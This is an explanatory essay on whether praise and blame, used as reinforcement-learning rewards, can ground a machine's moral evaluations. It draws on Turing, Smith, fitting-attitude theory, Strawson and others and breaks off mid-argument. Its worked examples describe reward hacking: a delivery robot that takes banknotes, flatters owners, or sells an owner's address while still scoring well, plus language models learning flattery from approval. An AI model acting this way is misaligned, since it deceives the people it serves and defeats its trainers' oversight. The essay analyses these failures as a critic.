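# Praise and blame as training signals for moral evaluation

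## The question and the terms it uses

People use praise and blame to express approval or disapproval of someone for what that person did. One effect is to change what the person does next. Designers of learning machines do this with a *training signal*, which is any quantity that a learning process uses to change how an agent behaves. A machine can therefore learn from praise and blame to rate some actions above others. It is much less clear whether these ratings can be moral evaluations of the actions or only record what people praise or blame.

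An example helps separate the parts of the problem. An agent, such as a delivery robot, finds a lost wallet and returns it to the owner, who says, "Thank you, that was honest of you."

### How a learner stores praise

For these words to train anything, a designer has to turn them into a *reward*: a number that the learner receives after an action, and whose total over time the training pushes it to make as large as possible. Let praise count as r = 1, blame as r = −1 and silence as r = 0. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward that follows from returning a wallet. After each occasion it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that has just arrived:

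Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and α, the step size, sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update. With a starting value of 0 and α = 0.5, the first praise moves Q to 0.5. The second closes half the remaining gap, giving 0.75, and the third gives 0.875. After n rounds of praise the estimate is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 without passing it.

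Recent rewards weigh most in this estimate. If the fourth owner wrongly accuses the agent of theft, Q drops from 0.875 to −0.0625, so one rebuke cancels three rounds of thanks. A smaller step size makes the learner slower but steadier. At α = 0.1, the three praises raise Q only to 0.271, and the rebuke lowers it to about 0.14.

The learner keeps only the number, which does not record the word "honest", who spoke, or the speaker's reasons. If each of the three owners had silently handed over a coin instead, and the designer had counted a coin as 1, the stored value would also be 0.875.

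Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies training by reward, has a standard vocabulary that extends this small case. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, gives the usual definitions. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. It may involve chance, as when the agent returns nine wallets in ten. The *action value*, Q, is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow from an action, including reward that comes later:

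Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the owner's thanks arrive three steps after the act and γ = 0.9, they add 0.73 to the total instead of 1. The action value is the agent's learned evaluation of the act. Most of the difficulties concern what kind of evaluation it is.

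The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average result in that situation. Suppose the agent values returning a wallet at 0.875 and keeping it at 0, and does each half of the time. Its average result is then 0.4375, so returning has an advantage of +0.4375 and keeping has one of −0.4375. Once the agent returns every wallet it finds, its average result rises to 0.875 and the advantage of returning falls to zero, although its action value is still 0.875. If a designer uses praise to train the wrong one of these two quantities, the agent will learn something other than what the praiser had in mind.

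Reward also differs from instruction. A rebuke for keeping the wallet lowers the value the agent assigns to keeping it, but does not indicate whether the agent should have looked for the owner, gone to the police or left the wallet where it lay. The agent has to find the better action by trying alternatives, so designers usually make it act at random now and then. Otherwise it might never return the wallet, and so never learn that returning it earns thanks.

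People cannot comment on millions of actions, so designers often collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model on them. This *approval model*, which engineers mostly call a reward model, predicts how much people would approve of an action, and that prediction serves as the reward.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get much of their manner from training of this kind. Lambert describes a basic three-step recipe. Developers first take a model that can only continue a text and train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they show people several answers to the same request, record which ones people prefer, and train the approval model on those choices so that it can score any answer. In the last step the language model writes many answers, the approval model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make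 high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about and can diverge from it. Lambert treats over-optimisation, in which training pushes the score too far, as a constant risk of the method. Developers also replace many of the human judges with a language model, which compares answers using written principles or marks them against a checklist for that request.

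Little of this approval is moral. Lambert describes the preference stage as mostly about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, though developers have also used it to make models less harmful. A person may prefer an answer for its tone, length or honesty, and the score mixes all of these.

An openly moral signal is easier to find in simulations. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) describes a small world where agents look for food, beg, and sometimes fall into water. One type of agent learns from praise and blame alone. Other agents praise it for telling the truth about where food is, for sharing, and for saving the drowning, and they blame it for lying, cowardice and egocentrism. Each response raises or lowers an internal score, which strengthens or weakens the tendency that led to the act. A selfish type in the same world learns from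 its own interest, so ignoring a beggar raises its score. The same learning arithmetic can serve both types, so any moral content has to come from the responses and from how the agent interprets them.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal to teach machines in this way is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing discussed educating simple machines by rewards and punishments. One design had two inputs for the teacher, one for pleasure or reward and the other for pain or punishment.

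Turing (1950) made the idea famous two years later, in the paper that also introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Nobody knew how to write a program that simulated an adult mind, so he suggested writing one that simulated a child's mind, which he hoped would need rather little mechanism, and then educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, alter the design and try again. The machine should be less likely to repeat events that shortly preceded a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat those that led up to a reward signal. Turing added that this presupposes no feelings on the machine's part. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

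Turing also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined how sore a child would be after discovering the text of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to memorize, through a game of twenty questions in which every "no" is a blow. In the wallet case, three responses, each either praise or blame, can settle at most three yes-or-no questions, which is enough to single out one rule among eight. To single out one among a thousand possible rules about lost property, a teacher would need at least ten responses, even if each one split the remaining rules in half.

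Turing's remedy was to add what he called "unemotional" channels. The teacher uses rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, then sends orders such as "Do your homework now" without any reward attached. Because the orders tell the machine what to do, it needs far fewer punishments.

Human praise both rewards and informs. "That was honest of you" is pleasant to hear, and it also names the feature of the act that earned the approval. A designer who records it as r = 1 keeps the reward but discards the words. The lack of information that Turing described is therefore a limitation of the number more than of praise as people ordinarily give it. A learner that can process the words has more information to learn from, though it may not interpret them as a moral judgement.

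Turing's account has a second difficulty, which he passed over quickly. He described learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". The same behaviour may satisfy both, but Turing also remarked that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil. A teacher who sees only that the pupil returned the wallet cannot tell whether the pupil has learned to satisfy the teacher or to meet the other criterion.

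### Three questions in one

Praise is something people do, as when an owner thanks an agent. Praiseworthiness means deserving praise, whether or not anyone gives it. Adam Smith based much of his eighteenth-century account of conscience on this difference. Blame and blameworthiness differ in the same way. An agent that learns from people's responses observes only the praise or blame they give, not whether it is deserved.

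Moral judgements also come in two forms, and a single number can easily blur the difference between them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) sets out the standard view for engineers. On this view, right and wrong are verdicts with nothing in between, while good and bad, better and worse, are matters of degree and allow for a neutral middle. Returning the wallet the same evening is better than returning it after a month, but both may be right. A reward fits judgements of degree more naturally, because no mark on the scale below 0.875 shows where wrong ends and right begins.

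Knoks and Slavkovik complain that researchers who want moral agents mostly let people train the agents or comment on their behaviour, without asking whether the training is appropriate or the information people provide is suitable. They want clearer criteria for when such an agent's behaviour counts as moral. Part of the difficulty is that "Can praise and blame ground an agent's moral evaluations?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

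*Can praise and blame train an agent at all?* They clearly can in the wallet case, provided that someone converts the response into a number and the agent does the act that earns it at least once. Outside simple cases like this, praise may come late or not at all, and two people may respond to the same act in opposite ways. We would need experiments to find out how well an agent learns under these conditions, but the results would not be specific to morality, since they would apply equally to coins.

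*Does the agent learn the judgement that people express?* The owner meant that returning the wallet was honest. The three episodes fit that lesson, but they fit "return a wallet when the owner can see you" and "do whatever makes people say thank you" equally well. These rules all predict the same behaviour in those episodes and lead to the same 0.875. They predict different behaviour in other circumstances, which an observer could test by leaving a wallet in an empty street or giving the agent a way to collect thanks without returning anything. An agent that empties the wallet, hands it back and leaves before the owner looks inside has learned from praise without learning honesty. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on a reward while failing at what the reward was meant to measure.

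*Are the judgements correct?* Suppose the agent lives among pickpockets, who praise it for keeping the wallets it finds. The update works as before, and after three rounds the value of keeping a wallet is 0.875. The agent may even understand its teachers' standard perfectly and apply it when nobody is watching. Most people would still say that it has learned to rate a wrong action highly, because its teachers approved of the wrong thing. That answer assumes that the pickpockets can be mistaken about what is right. Someone who thinks that moral standards are just a community's shared attitudes will have to explain which community counts, and why.

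A positive answer to one question is not evidence for the next. If praise quickly produces helpful behaviour in an experiment, that is evidence that praise can train an agent. But the result doesn't settle what the agent took the praise to mean, and it is not evidence about whether the people who gave the praise were good judges.

### Two senses of "grounded"

The word "grounded" can cause the same confusion because it has two senses. In the first, an evaluation is grounded in praise if praise produced it. For example, the agent rates returning wallets at 0.875 because people praised it three times. Anyone with the training records can check this causal claim. In the second, an evaluation is grounded if it is based on the moral facts or standards that praise is meant to express. The rating is then high because returning wallets is honest, and it would be mistaken if returning them were not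 honest.

Either can occur without the other. The pickpockets' pupil has ratings that come entirely from praise but answer to nothing most people would recognise as a moral standard. A programmer who types in a high value for returning wallets produces a rating that agrees with morality without any praise. But agreeing with a standard is weaker than answering to one, because the typed-in value would stay the same even if the wallet held the keys to someone else's house and the person asking for it were a burglar.

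Machine-learning researchers also use the word in a way that fits neither sense exactly. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call a reward grounded when it comes from the environment and measures the effects of the agent's actions. They contrast it with human "prejudgement", in which an expert judges whether an action is good before its consequences are known. They argue that an agent that learns only from prejudgement cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

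Praise can be either a prejudgement or a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. An annotator who reads a description of the wallet episode and marks it as good is prejudging it. The owner who has her money back is reporting an effect, much like the person in Silver and Sutton's example who says whether a cake was tasty, and they allow that grounded rewards may come from people in this way. The distinction is useful because the owner knows something about the outcome that the annotator has to guess. But it concerns whether a reward reflects actual consequences, and observing a consequence does not by itself show whether it is right or wrong. Silver and Sutton would let users choose and correct the signals an agent pursues, which brings human judgement back into the choice of reward. Their list of possible reward signals includes health metrics, exam results and profit, and the pickpockets'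 pupil does well by the last of these.

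## Being praised and deserving praise

The pickpockets praise their pupil for keeping wallets, but most people would say the pupil doesn't deserve it. That judgment requires an idea of deserving praise that goes beyond receiving it. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, developed one by asking what people want when they want praise.

### Smith's two desires

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith argued that people want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy, or "the natural and proper object of praise". They likewise dread both being blamed and being blameworthy. Whether someone is praiseworthy or blameworthy depends on what other people's sentiments ought to be, not on what they actually are.

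Smith denied that the love of praiseworthiness derives "altogether" from the love of praise, though he thought that the two often blend and that people may not know which one motivates them. In the simpler theory he rejected, a child hears praise for honesty, enjoys it, and in time comes to care about honesty. The wallet agent acquires its values in roughly this way.

Adam Smith argued that when we admire people's character, we want to be like them. Getting the same applause would not satisfy this wish, because we also have to believe that we are admirable for the same things. To find out whether we are, we have to become "impartial spectators" of our own conduct and look at it as someone else would. Smith thought that we approve or disapprove of ourselves by the same principle that we apply to others. When other people then praise us, we are pleased because their praise confirms what we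 had already found. Smith concluded that people love praise in great part because they love being praiseworthy.

Smith supported this with cases in which people are praised without deserving it, or deserve praise without getting it. A woman who wears make-up should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion. When people applaud us for something we did not do, or for a motive we did not have, they applaud "not us, but another person". A man whose good conduct will never come to light can still take comfort in it, since he knows how others would regard him if they knew the truth. Smith admitted that some people enjoy applause they have not earned, such as the liar who entertains company with invented adventures and the man who pretends to high rank. He called this vanity and thought it common. These are one man's observations, and they cannot show how many people care more about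 merit than applause, but they support the distinction by showing that someone can want either without the other.

Smith also explained why people need both desires. Someone who wanted only approval would want to appear fit for society, and would therefore pretend to virtue and conceal vice, which an engineer would recognise as reward hacking. To want to actually be fit for society, a person must also want to be what ought to be approved of.

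Smith wrote that a wise man rejects applause he has not earned, but that a serious false accusation can torment him. His example was Jean Calas, whom the authorities in Toulouse broke on the wheel and burnt for the supposed murder of his son. When the monk attending the execution urged him to confess, Calas asked, "can you yourself bring yourself to believe that I am guilty?" Smith offered several reasons for the difference. Pain is generally sharper than the corresponding pleasure. People readily believe a man who disclaims a good deed but may doubt one who denies a crime. And hardly anyone knows perfectly what he is capable of, so other people's suspicion can unsettle even someone who knows what he did.

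Smith imagined two courts to describe how a person copes with mistaken praise and blame. Other people, "the man without", judge first. The person can then appeal to "the man within the breast", an imagined spectator who is impartial and well informed. This inner judge can humble someone applauded for another person's deed, and can acquit someone whom everyone wrongly accuses. But when all the real spectators loudly condemn an innocent man, the inner judge acquits him only "with fear and hesitation", and Smith thought the man's remaining comfort was to appeal to God.

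The wallet agent evaluates its actions only by the praise and blame it receives from others. A person who returned a wallet and was wrongly accused of theft could decide that the owner was mistaken and think no worse of returning wallets. The agent can't do this because its update formula has no term for a mistaken response.

### When blame is fitting

Smith's idea of a "proper object" survives in modern *fitting-attitude* theories of value. A response is *fitting* when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. On these theories, an act is blameworthy if blame is a fitting response to it, and it is blameworthy because blame is fitting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Christopher Howard (2023) calls the first claim close to a platitude. The second claim distinguishes these theories, since an opponent could accept the first but say that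 blame is fitting because the act is blameworthy.

Howard points out that someone can be blameworthy without anyone knowing it. If the robot takes a banknote from the wallet and no one notices, blame would be fitting even though the training signal is zero or, if the owner thanks the robot, positive. Similarly, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that being funny means meriting amusement, which is different from causing it, according to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For example, an employee's loud laughter at a manager's joke doesn't make the joke funnier.

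Many philosophers have tried to explain "merits" in terms of reasons. On this view, someone is admirable if there are reasons to admire them, and blameworthy if there are reasons to blame them. This is attractive because reasons are familiar from other parts of life, but people can have good reasons to admire or blame someone who doesn't merit it.

### The demon who demands admiration

Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) have the demon demand admiration for himself instead. You then have a strong reason to admire him, but he clearly isn't admirable, so having a reason to admire someone is not enough to make him admirable. The threat is a reason of the wrong kind,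 and philosophers call the task of separating such reasons from the right ones the *wrong kind of reason problem*.

D'Arms and Jacobson had raised the problem in 2000 with a case that runs in the opposite direction. You have a rich, generous and touchy friend who will give you less if he suspects you of envying his possessions. That is a good reason not to envy him, and you might also think it wrong to be pained by a friend's good fortune, but neither reason bears on whether his possessions are enviable. They called the inference from "it would be wrong to feel this" to "this feeling does not fit its object" the "moralistic fallacy".

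People often give praise for reasons of this kind. A guest praises a bad dinner out of politeness, and a teacher praises a clumsy first attempt to keep the pupil trying. Both may be right to do so, even though the dinner is bad and the attempt clumsy. (Whether useful blame can also be deserved is a separate, long-running dispute.) A learner can also create such reasons. If the robot won't return the wallet until the owner thanks it, she has the same kind of reason to thank the robot as the demon's victim has to admire the demon.

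Two proposals would exclude these reasons. The first, based on a distinction of Derek Parfit's, counts only reasons that come from the object and ignores those that come from having the attitude. It handles the mud case, where the reason comes from the effect of preferring the mud. It fails with the demon who wants admiration, because his readiness to punish is a prominent fact about him. The second proposal says the threat is only a reason to *want* to admire him, not a reason to admire him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the demon attaches the penalty to the admiration itself. They see no ground for holding that useful effects can give people reasons to act but not reasons for attitudes.

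They propose that a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and be what the person admires the object for. Courage meets both conditions because it gives us a reason to admire a brave woman, and we admire her for it. The demon's threat normally meets only the first, because a victim who managed to admire the demon would have to admire him for something else, such as his cunning.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen long thought that this was enough, until their colleague Folke Tersman suggested a demon who demands admiration precisely for his determination to punish those who do not admire him. That determination is then both the reason to admire him and what he is to be admired for, yet the demon is still despicable. D'Arms replied that to admire a feature is to see it as a strength, whereas the threat justifies admiration only because we want to avoid pain, regardless of any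 strength it displays. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen found this promising for admiration but doubted that it would work for desire, which has no such built-in concern. They also noted that "strength" may already mean something good, in which case the explanation of value would be circular.

They left the problem open. Howard reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that no way of drawing the line using only reasons and non-normative properties has won wide acceptance since. Several philosophers now take fittingness as basic instead. On their view, the demon's threat is a real reason to admire him but does nothing to make admiration fitting. Critics object that this explains little to anyone who did not already understand "fitting".

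The dispute matters in practice to a designer who wants to count only praise that people give for the right kind of reason. The designer can easily write rules for familiar cases, such as a rule to ignore any thanks that the robot extracted by holding on to the wallet. But nobody has found a general rule that avoids using the notion of merit.

### The argument against actual praise

These distinctions lead to an argument against training an agent on the praise that people actually give:

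1. A learner comes to value whatever predicts its reward.
2. People give praise for flattery, for appearances and for their own advantage, as well as for merit.
3. Therefore a learner whose reward is people's praise comes to value flattery, appearances and other people's advantage, as well as merit.

The first premise describes the update formula well, provided that the robot sometimes tries complimenting someone. But the learner responds to averages, so careless mistakes need not mislead it. Suppose owners respond wrongly at random 30% of the time, blaming good acts and praising bad ones. A good act then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and a bad one −0.4. Both values are closer to zero than they would be without mistakes, but good acts still rank above bad ones as long as the owners are wrong less than half the time. Below that rate, mistakes can change the ranking only if they favour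 some acts over others.

Smith repeats the old officers' complaint that flattery at court often wins promotion more reliably than service in the field. He also argues that poets worry about public opinion and form cabals to influence it because nobody can prove that a poem is beautiful. Mathematicians can prove their results, so they mostly ignore neglect and have little use for intrigue. The two best mathematicians Smith had known, Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, never seemed uneasy when the public overlooked their work. Smith's evidence is anecdotal and he was describing his friends, but he plausibly suggests that the harder it is to check merit, the more a person can gain by influencing the judges. Moral conduct is often hard to check, especially its motives. Smith observed that spectators attribute a good deed to vanity or to virtue partly according to whether they like the person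 who did it.

A small calculation puts the premises together. Suppose 70% of owners thank the robot when it brings back a wallet, and a compliment raises this to 95%. The robot can also take a banknote first. One owner in ten counts the money at once and blames the robot if any is missing, and the others respond as if nothing were wrong. With thanks worth 1, silence 0 and blame −1, taking a note without paying a compliment earns 0.9 × 0.70 − 0.1 = 0.53 on average. The four options have these values:

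| | No compliment | Compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Returns all the money | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Takes a banknote first | 0.53 | 0.755 |

Honesty adds 0.17 to the robot's reward when it gives no compliment and 0.195 when it does. The compliment adds 0.25 for an honest robot and 0.225 for a thieving one, so it raises the reward more than honesty does in either case. A thieving robot that gives the compliment therefore scores higher than an honest one that doesn't.

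The argument's conclusion holds in this example, but it is milder than it may sound. The robot's best option is to return everything and give the compliment, so it learns both to flatter and to be honest. But if honesty reduced the robot's reward by more than 0.195, perhaps because a robot that steals finishes its deliveries sooner, stealing and giving a compliment would become the best choice. The damage done by using praise as a signal therefore depends on how much reward the robot loses by being honest, how often people check, and how strongly they respond to charm. Developers of language models face the same trade-off when they train on users' approval and get flattery.

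The argument also has a gap, since it assumes the learner wants praise for its own sake. Smith described a man who has bribed all his judges. Their unanimous verdict wins him the lawsuit but cannot assure him that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed them. Similarly, someone who valued praise only as evidence of merit would have no motive to obtain it unfairly.

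The same holds for a machine that treats praise as evidence. Suppose the robot gives even odds that it is all right to open a wallet to look for an address. If it is, 80% of owners will thank the robot afterwards; if not, 40% will. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, one "thank you" raises the probability that opening wallets is all right from 1/2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 2/3. But if the robot also pays a compliment so charming that every owner thanks it regardless, the probability stays at 1/2, and the robot learns nothing from the thanks about whether it may open wallets.

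This weakens the argument considerably for one kind of learner, but that learner has to know how often people thank a robot for acceptable acts and how often for unacceptable ones. The robot cannot learn this from thanks alone, because it would already have to know which acts were acceptable. Smith's spectator needs similar knowledge, since he can dismiss praise as undeserved only if he knows what the person did and what deserves praise.

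### Idealising the judge

The main reply to the argument accepts both premises but changes the source of the praise. It proposes training the agent on what a better judge would say, so that the faults of real judges don't affect the training. Smith's friend David Hume had already described how people correct their sentiments. Kauppinen's *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* takes as its epigraph Hume's line that a feeling counts as moral approval only when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". Later philosophers call this the general point of view. A thief's partner may be glad of his skill, but to judge his character she has to disregard her share of the money.

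Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, turned the idea into a definition in 1952. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines each of them vividly, has no personal stake or particular attachment, judges consistently, and is otherwise normal. Firth was explaining what moral words mean, whereas Hume and Smith, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* makes clear, had mainly been asking a psychological question about what in human nature explains why people approve and blame.

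An ideal observer would know about the missing banknote and would not care about the compliment. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, returning the money scores 1 and stealing from it scores −1, whether or not the person is charming, so premise 2 no longer applies.

The demon case is harder to exclude. Imagining judges whom nobody threatens does not exclude it because, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out, the demon could promise a reward instead. Excluding every effect of an attitude would still not be enough, because some attitudes may be valuable in themselves whatever their objects are like. Even an impartial judge might favour misplaced admiration. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen supposes that sincerely admiring the dictator Kim Jong-un would save a hundred dissidents. A kind and well-informed spectator would surely want you to admire him. Kauppinen answers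 that the spectator would approve of your *having* the attitude without endorsing the attitude itself. Admiration disposes people to imitate, and the spectator would endorse it only if she wanted you to succeed in imitating Kim. She does not, so the admiration is useful without being fitting.

David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise the judge. If we trust an informed and impartial judge because such judges are more likely to get things right, then what is right doesn't depend on the judge, who only detects it. If the judge's approval is what makes acts right, it is unclear why the judge should need those qualities rather than others. Kauppinen replies that people idealise to solve a practical problem. Hume noticed that partial judgements lead people into "perpetual contradictions" with one another, and Smith noticed that people who never leave their own point of view become intolerable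 company. An impartial standpoint lets people with different interests agree, whether or not there is an independent moral truth. This explains why we idealise, but whether a standpoint designed to reduce conflict can also settle what is right depends on one's view of morality.

A designer's more immediate difficulty is that no ideal observer exists to provide the signal. Nobody knows every fact or lacks every attachment, so the learner's signal comes from real people or from a model they built. The designer can only estimate what an ideal observer would say, much as Smith's inner judge does when he pictures himself through other people's eyes.

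The estimate can still be better than raw praise. Kauppinen describes how people already discount some responses because of the circumstances in which they are given, and defer to others. A designer could ask a stranger to count the money in every wallet, and make sure that the stranger never hears the robot speak. The pickpockets profit from the thefts they praise, so the designer has a reason to discount their verdict without first deciding that theft is wrong.

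Each of these corrections removes a fault that someone has already noticed, but the learner is still rewarded for any that remain. If the stranger counts the money but does not ask what else the robot did, the robot can copy the owner's address, sell it and still receive full marks. The ideal observer would have disapproved, but the robot learns only from the stranger's score. The crowd can similarly shake the verdict of Smith's inner judge.

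There may also be no single verdict to estimate. Kauppinen is hopeful that ideal judges would converge on plausible attitudes, but he does not try to show that they would. If two fully informed and impartial observers disagreed about whether the robot should open a wallet to look for an address, the designer would have to choose between them on some basis other than impartiality.

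## Blame that changes behaviour and blame that is deserved

Smith and the fitting-attitude theorists assume that someone can deserve blame whether or not the blame does any good. Other philosophers reject this and see praise and blame as incentives. They think a person is responsible for an act if an incentive could have changed it. If they are right, a designer who records a rebuke as −1 leaves out nothing important, because the rebuke was already a training signal.

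### Responsibility as susceptibility to incentives

Moritz Schlick was a key figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who distrusted traditional metaphysics. He thought the problem of free will came from vague words such as "freedom" and "will", and expected it to disappear once their meanings were clear (Bonicalzi, 2024, *Free Will A Pseudo Problem*). In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), Schlick defined freedom as the absence of compulsion. By this definition, a bank clerk with a gun at her head is unfree, but a woman who returns a wallet because her strict upbringing made her honest is free, since she is doing what she chooses.

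Responsibility then becomes a practical matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes a passage from the book in which Schlick wrote that to ask who is responsible is to ask for "the correct point of application of the motive". We want to know whose punishment or reward will work. Punishing the clerk would not prevent the next robbery, but punishing the gunman might, so the gunman is responsible. Schlick thought that this effect on behaviour was the only connection between a wrong and its penalty.

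The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), where he separated blame from what he called dispraise. To dispraise something is only to grade it as bad, as people might grade a soup or a horse. To blame someone is to dispraise what they did and also hold them responsible for it. For Smart, being responsible means only that they would have acted differently if they had a motive to.

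He illustrated this with two schoolboys who neglect their homework. *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson, 2019) quotes the passage at length. One boy, Tommy, is so stupid that threats and promises make no difference. The other is lazy. His laziness may be entirely the product of his environment, but a threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment too, and can change him. The schoolmaster can give both boys low marks, but it makes sense to blame only the lazy one.

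By this standard, the wallet robot is responsible as long as it is learning. If its designer sets the step size α to zero, the robot becomes like Tommy, and owners can grade its conduct but have no reason to blame it.

Suppose two robots both value keeping a found wallet at 0.875, and each receives one rebuke, worth −1. The robot with α = 0.5 lowers its estimate by 0.94, and the robot with α = 0.1 lowers it by 0.19. Blame is five times as effective on the first robot, but nobody would call it five times as responsible. Jefferson makes the same point about people. Children are easier to influence than adults, so if responsibility were proportional to influence, they would be more responsible than adults.

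Smart's account can also imply that we should blame the wrong person. R. Jay Wallace objected that it considers the effects on everyone whom a response might influence, when blame should concern the individual who did wrong. A delivery company could frighten its whole staff into honesty by accusing one innocent driver of theft. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes the opposite case, a wrongdoer who reacts badly to criticism. If flattery would improve him more, the account implies that we should flatter him. We can still criticise him behind his back, but then he deserves criticism only in the sense that a defective object does.

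### What Strawson thought was missing

P. F. Strawson thought these difficulties had a common source. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he described a dispute between "optimists" and "pessimists" about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Optimists such as Smart say determinism does not threaten blame, because blame changes behaviour whether or not determinism is true. Pessimists answer that nobody could deserve blame if determinism were true. Strawson thought the optimists were right not to be troubled by determinism but had given the wrong reason. He wrote that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as we understand it.

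Strawson began with ordinary feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the good or ill will that people show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes me resent him. Strawson called these feelings *reactive attitudes* and held that they express a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill. Indignation expresses the same demand on behalf of other people, and we feel guilt when we fail to meet it ourselves.

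The demand for goodwill explains how excuses work. When we accept "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", we conclude that the injury showed no ill will and stop resenting it, but we still demand goodwill from him. When we accept "he's only a child", we withdraw at least part of the demand. We then move towards what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, in which we see a person as someone to manage, cure or train. We may pity or even love him, but we can only pretend to quarrel with him.

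Schlick and Smart describe blame entirely from the objective attitude. The designer who sets r = −1 to lower the robot's estimate also takes this attitude. The owner who shouts "How could you?" at the robot does not take it, even if the designer converts her shout into the same number.

Strawson accepted that blame changes behaviour, and he granted that we may have good reason to drop a practice that turns out not to work. But he thought blame affects people as it does because it expresses an attitude they care about. Someone who learns that her friend's anger was a calculated attempt to improve her will probably take it differently.

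Strawson also refused to base the practice on an intuition that blame is fitting, which he called "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". He thought the whole network of attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. People can correct particular responses but cannot decide to give up resentment altogether. This part of his case is weaker for machines, because nobody has to resent a delivery robot and a company can choose whether to build robots that invite resentment. It is reasonable to ask what good building such robots would do.

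### Desert inside a useful practice

Several later philosophers have tried to keep Strawson's attitudes and still justify blame by its effects. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas does this by evaluating the practice as a whole. He argues that a system of praise and blame is justified if it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. The rules of that system then determine who is blameworthy. A football referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, even if the penalty will teach the player nothing, but the rule exists because it makes the game better. Similarly, Vargas says, indignation can have a proper place in the system even when it influences no one.

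In *Desert, Responsibility, and Justification*, Vargas (2015) defends this picture against widespread scepticism about responsibility among scientists, lawyers and philosophers. In a later paper, *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility*, he adds that the practices are useful because people depend on cooperation. Holding one another responsible makes people more likely to keep the norms that cooperation requires. It also lets them signal, by making some sacrifice, that they are suitable partners.

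Victoria McGeer also justifies blame by what it does for moral agency, but she thinks Vargas has left a gap. He explains separately which agents are responsible and what justifies the practice, so the practice might justify blaming someone who is not a responsible agent. Jefferson, whose view is close to McGeer's, closes most of the gap by defining a responsible agent as one whose moral agency other people can develop or sustain by holding that agent responsible. She accepts the odd results that psychopaths are not morally responsible if they really cannot learn from moral criticism, and that strictly speaking nobody can be blameworthy after death.

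These theories keep only a conditional form of desert. Jefferson says that if our ways of blaming turned out not to foster moral agency, we should abandon them where we can. People who believe that a murderer deserves blame whatever the effects will not recognise this as desert. But conditional desert does rule out both framing the innocent driver and measuring responsibility by step size, which Smart's theory could not do.

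The theories also give a designer a harder task than Smart's account does. Jefferson contrasts people with dogs, which we want only to change their behaviour, not to understand why the old behaviour was wrong. A robot that lowers the value it assigns to keeping wallets from 0.875 to −0.06 has done what we want of a dog. To count as responsible on Jefferson's account, it would have to become sensitive to the reasons why keeping a wallet is wrong, such as the owner needing the money for her rent.

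### Sripada's argument from the reward function

Chandra Sripada is a philosopher at the University of Michigan who also works in its psychiatry department. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he argues that agents built on reinforcement learning cannot be truly responsible for what they do, however much they learn.

Sripada's argument starts from the *reward function*, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. A designer or biology has to supply it before learning begins. Sripada calls it the agent's "North Star" because it settles what the agent seeks for its own sake. Suppose that cheese earns 10 and grapes earn 0. The agent may pick grapes by accident or because it does not know where the cheese is. But if it acts knowingly (for Sripada, with accurate estimates of future reward) and competently (without error), it will always go for the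 cheese. Likewise, an agent whose reward function favours bad actions cannot knowingly and competently choose the good ones.

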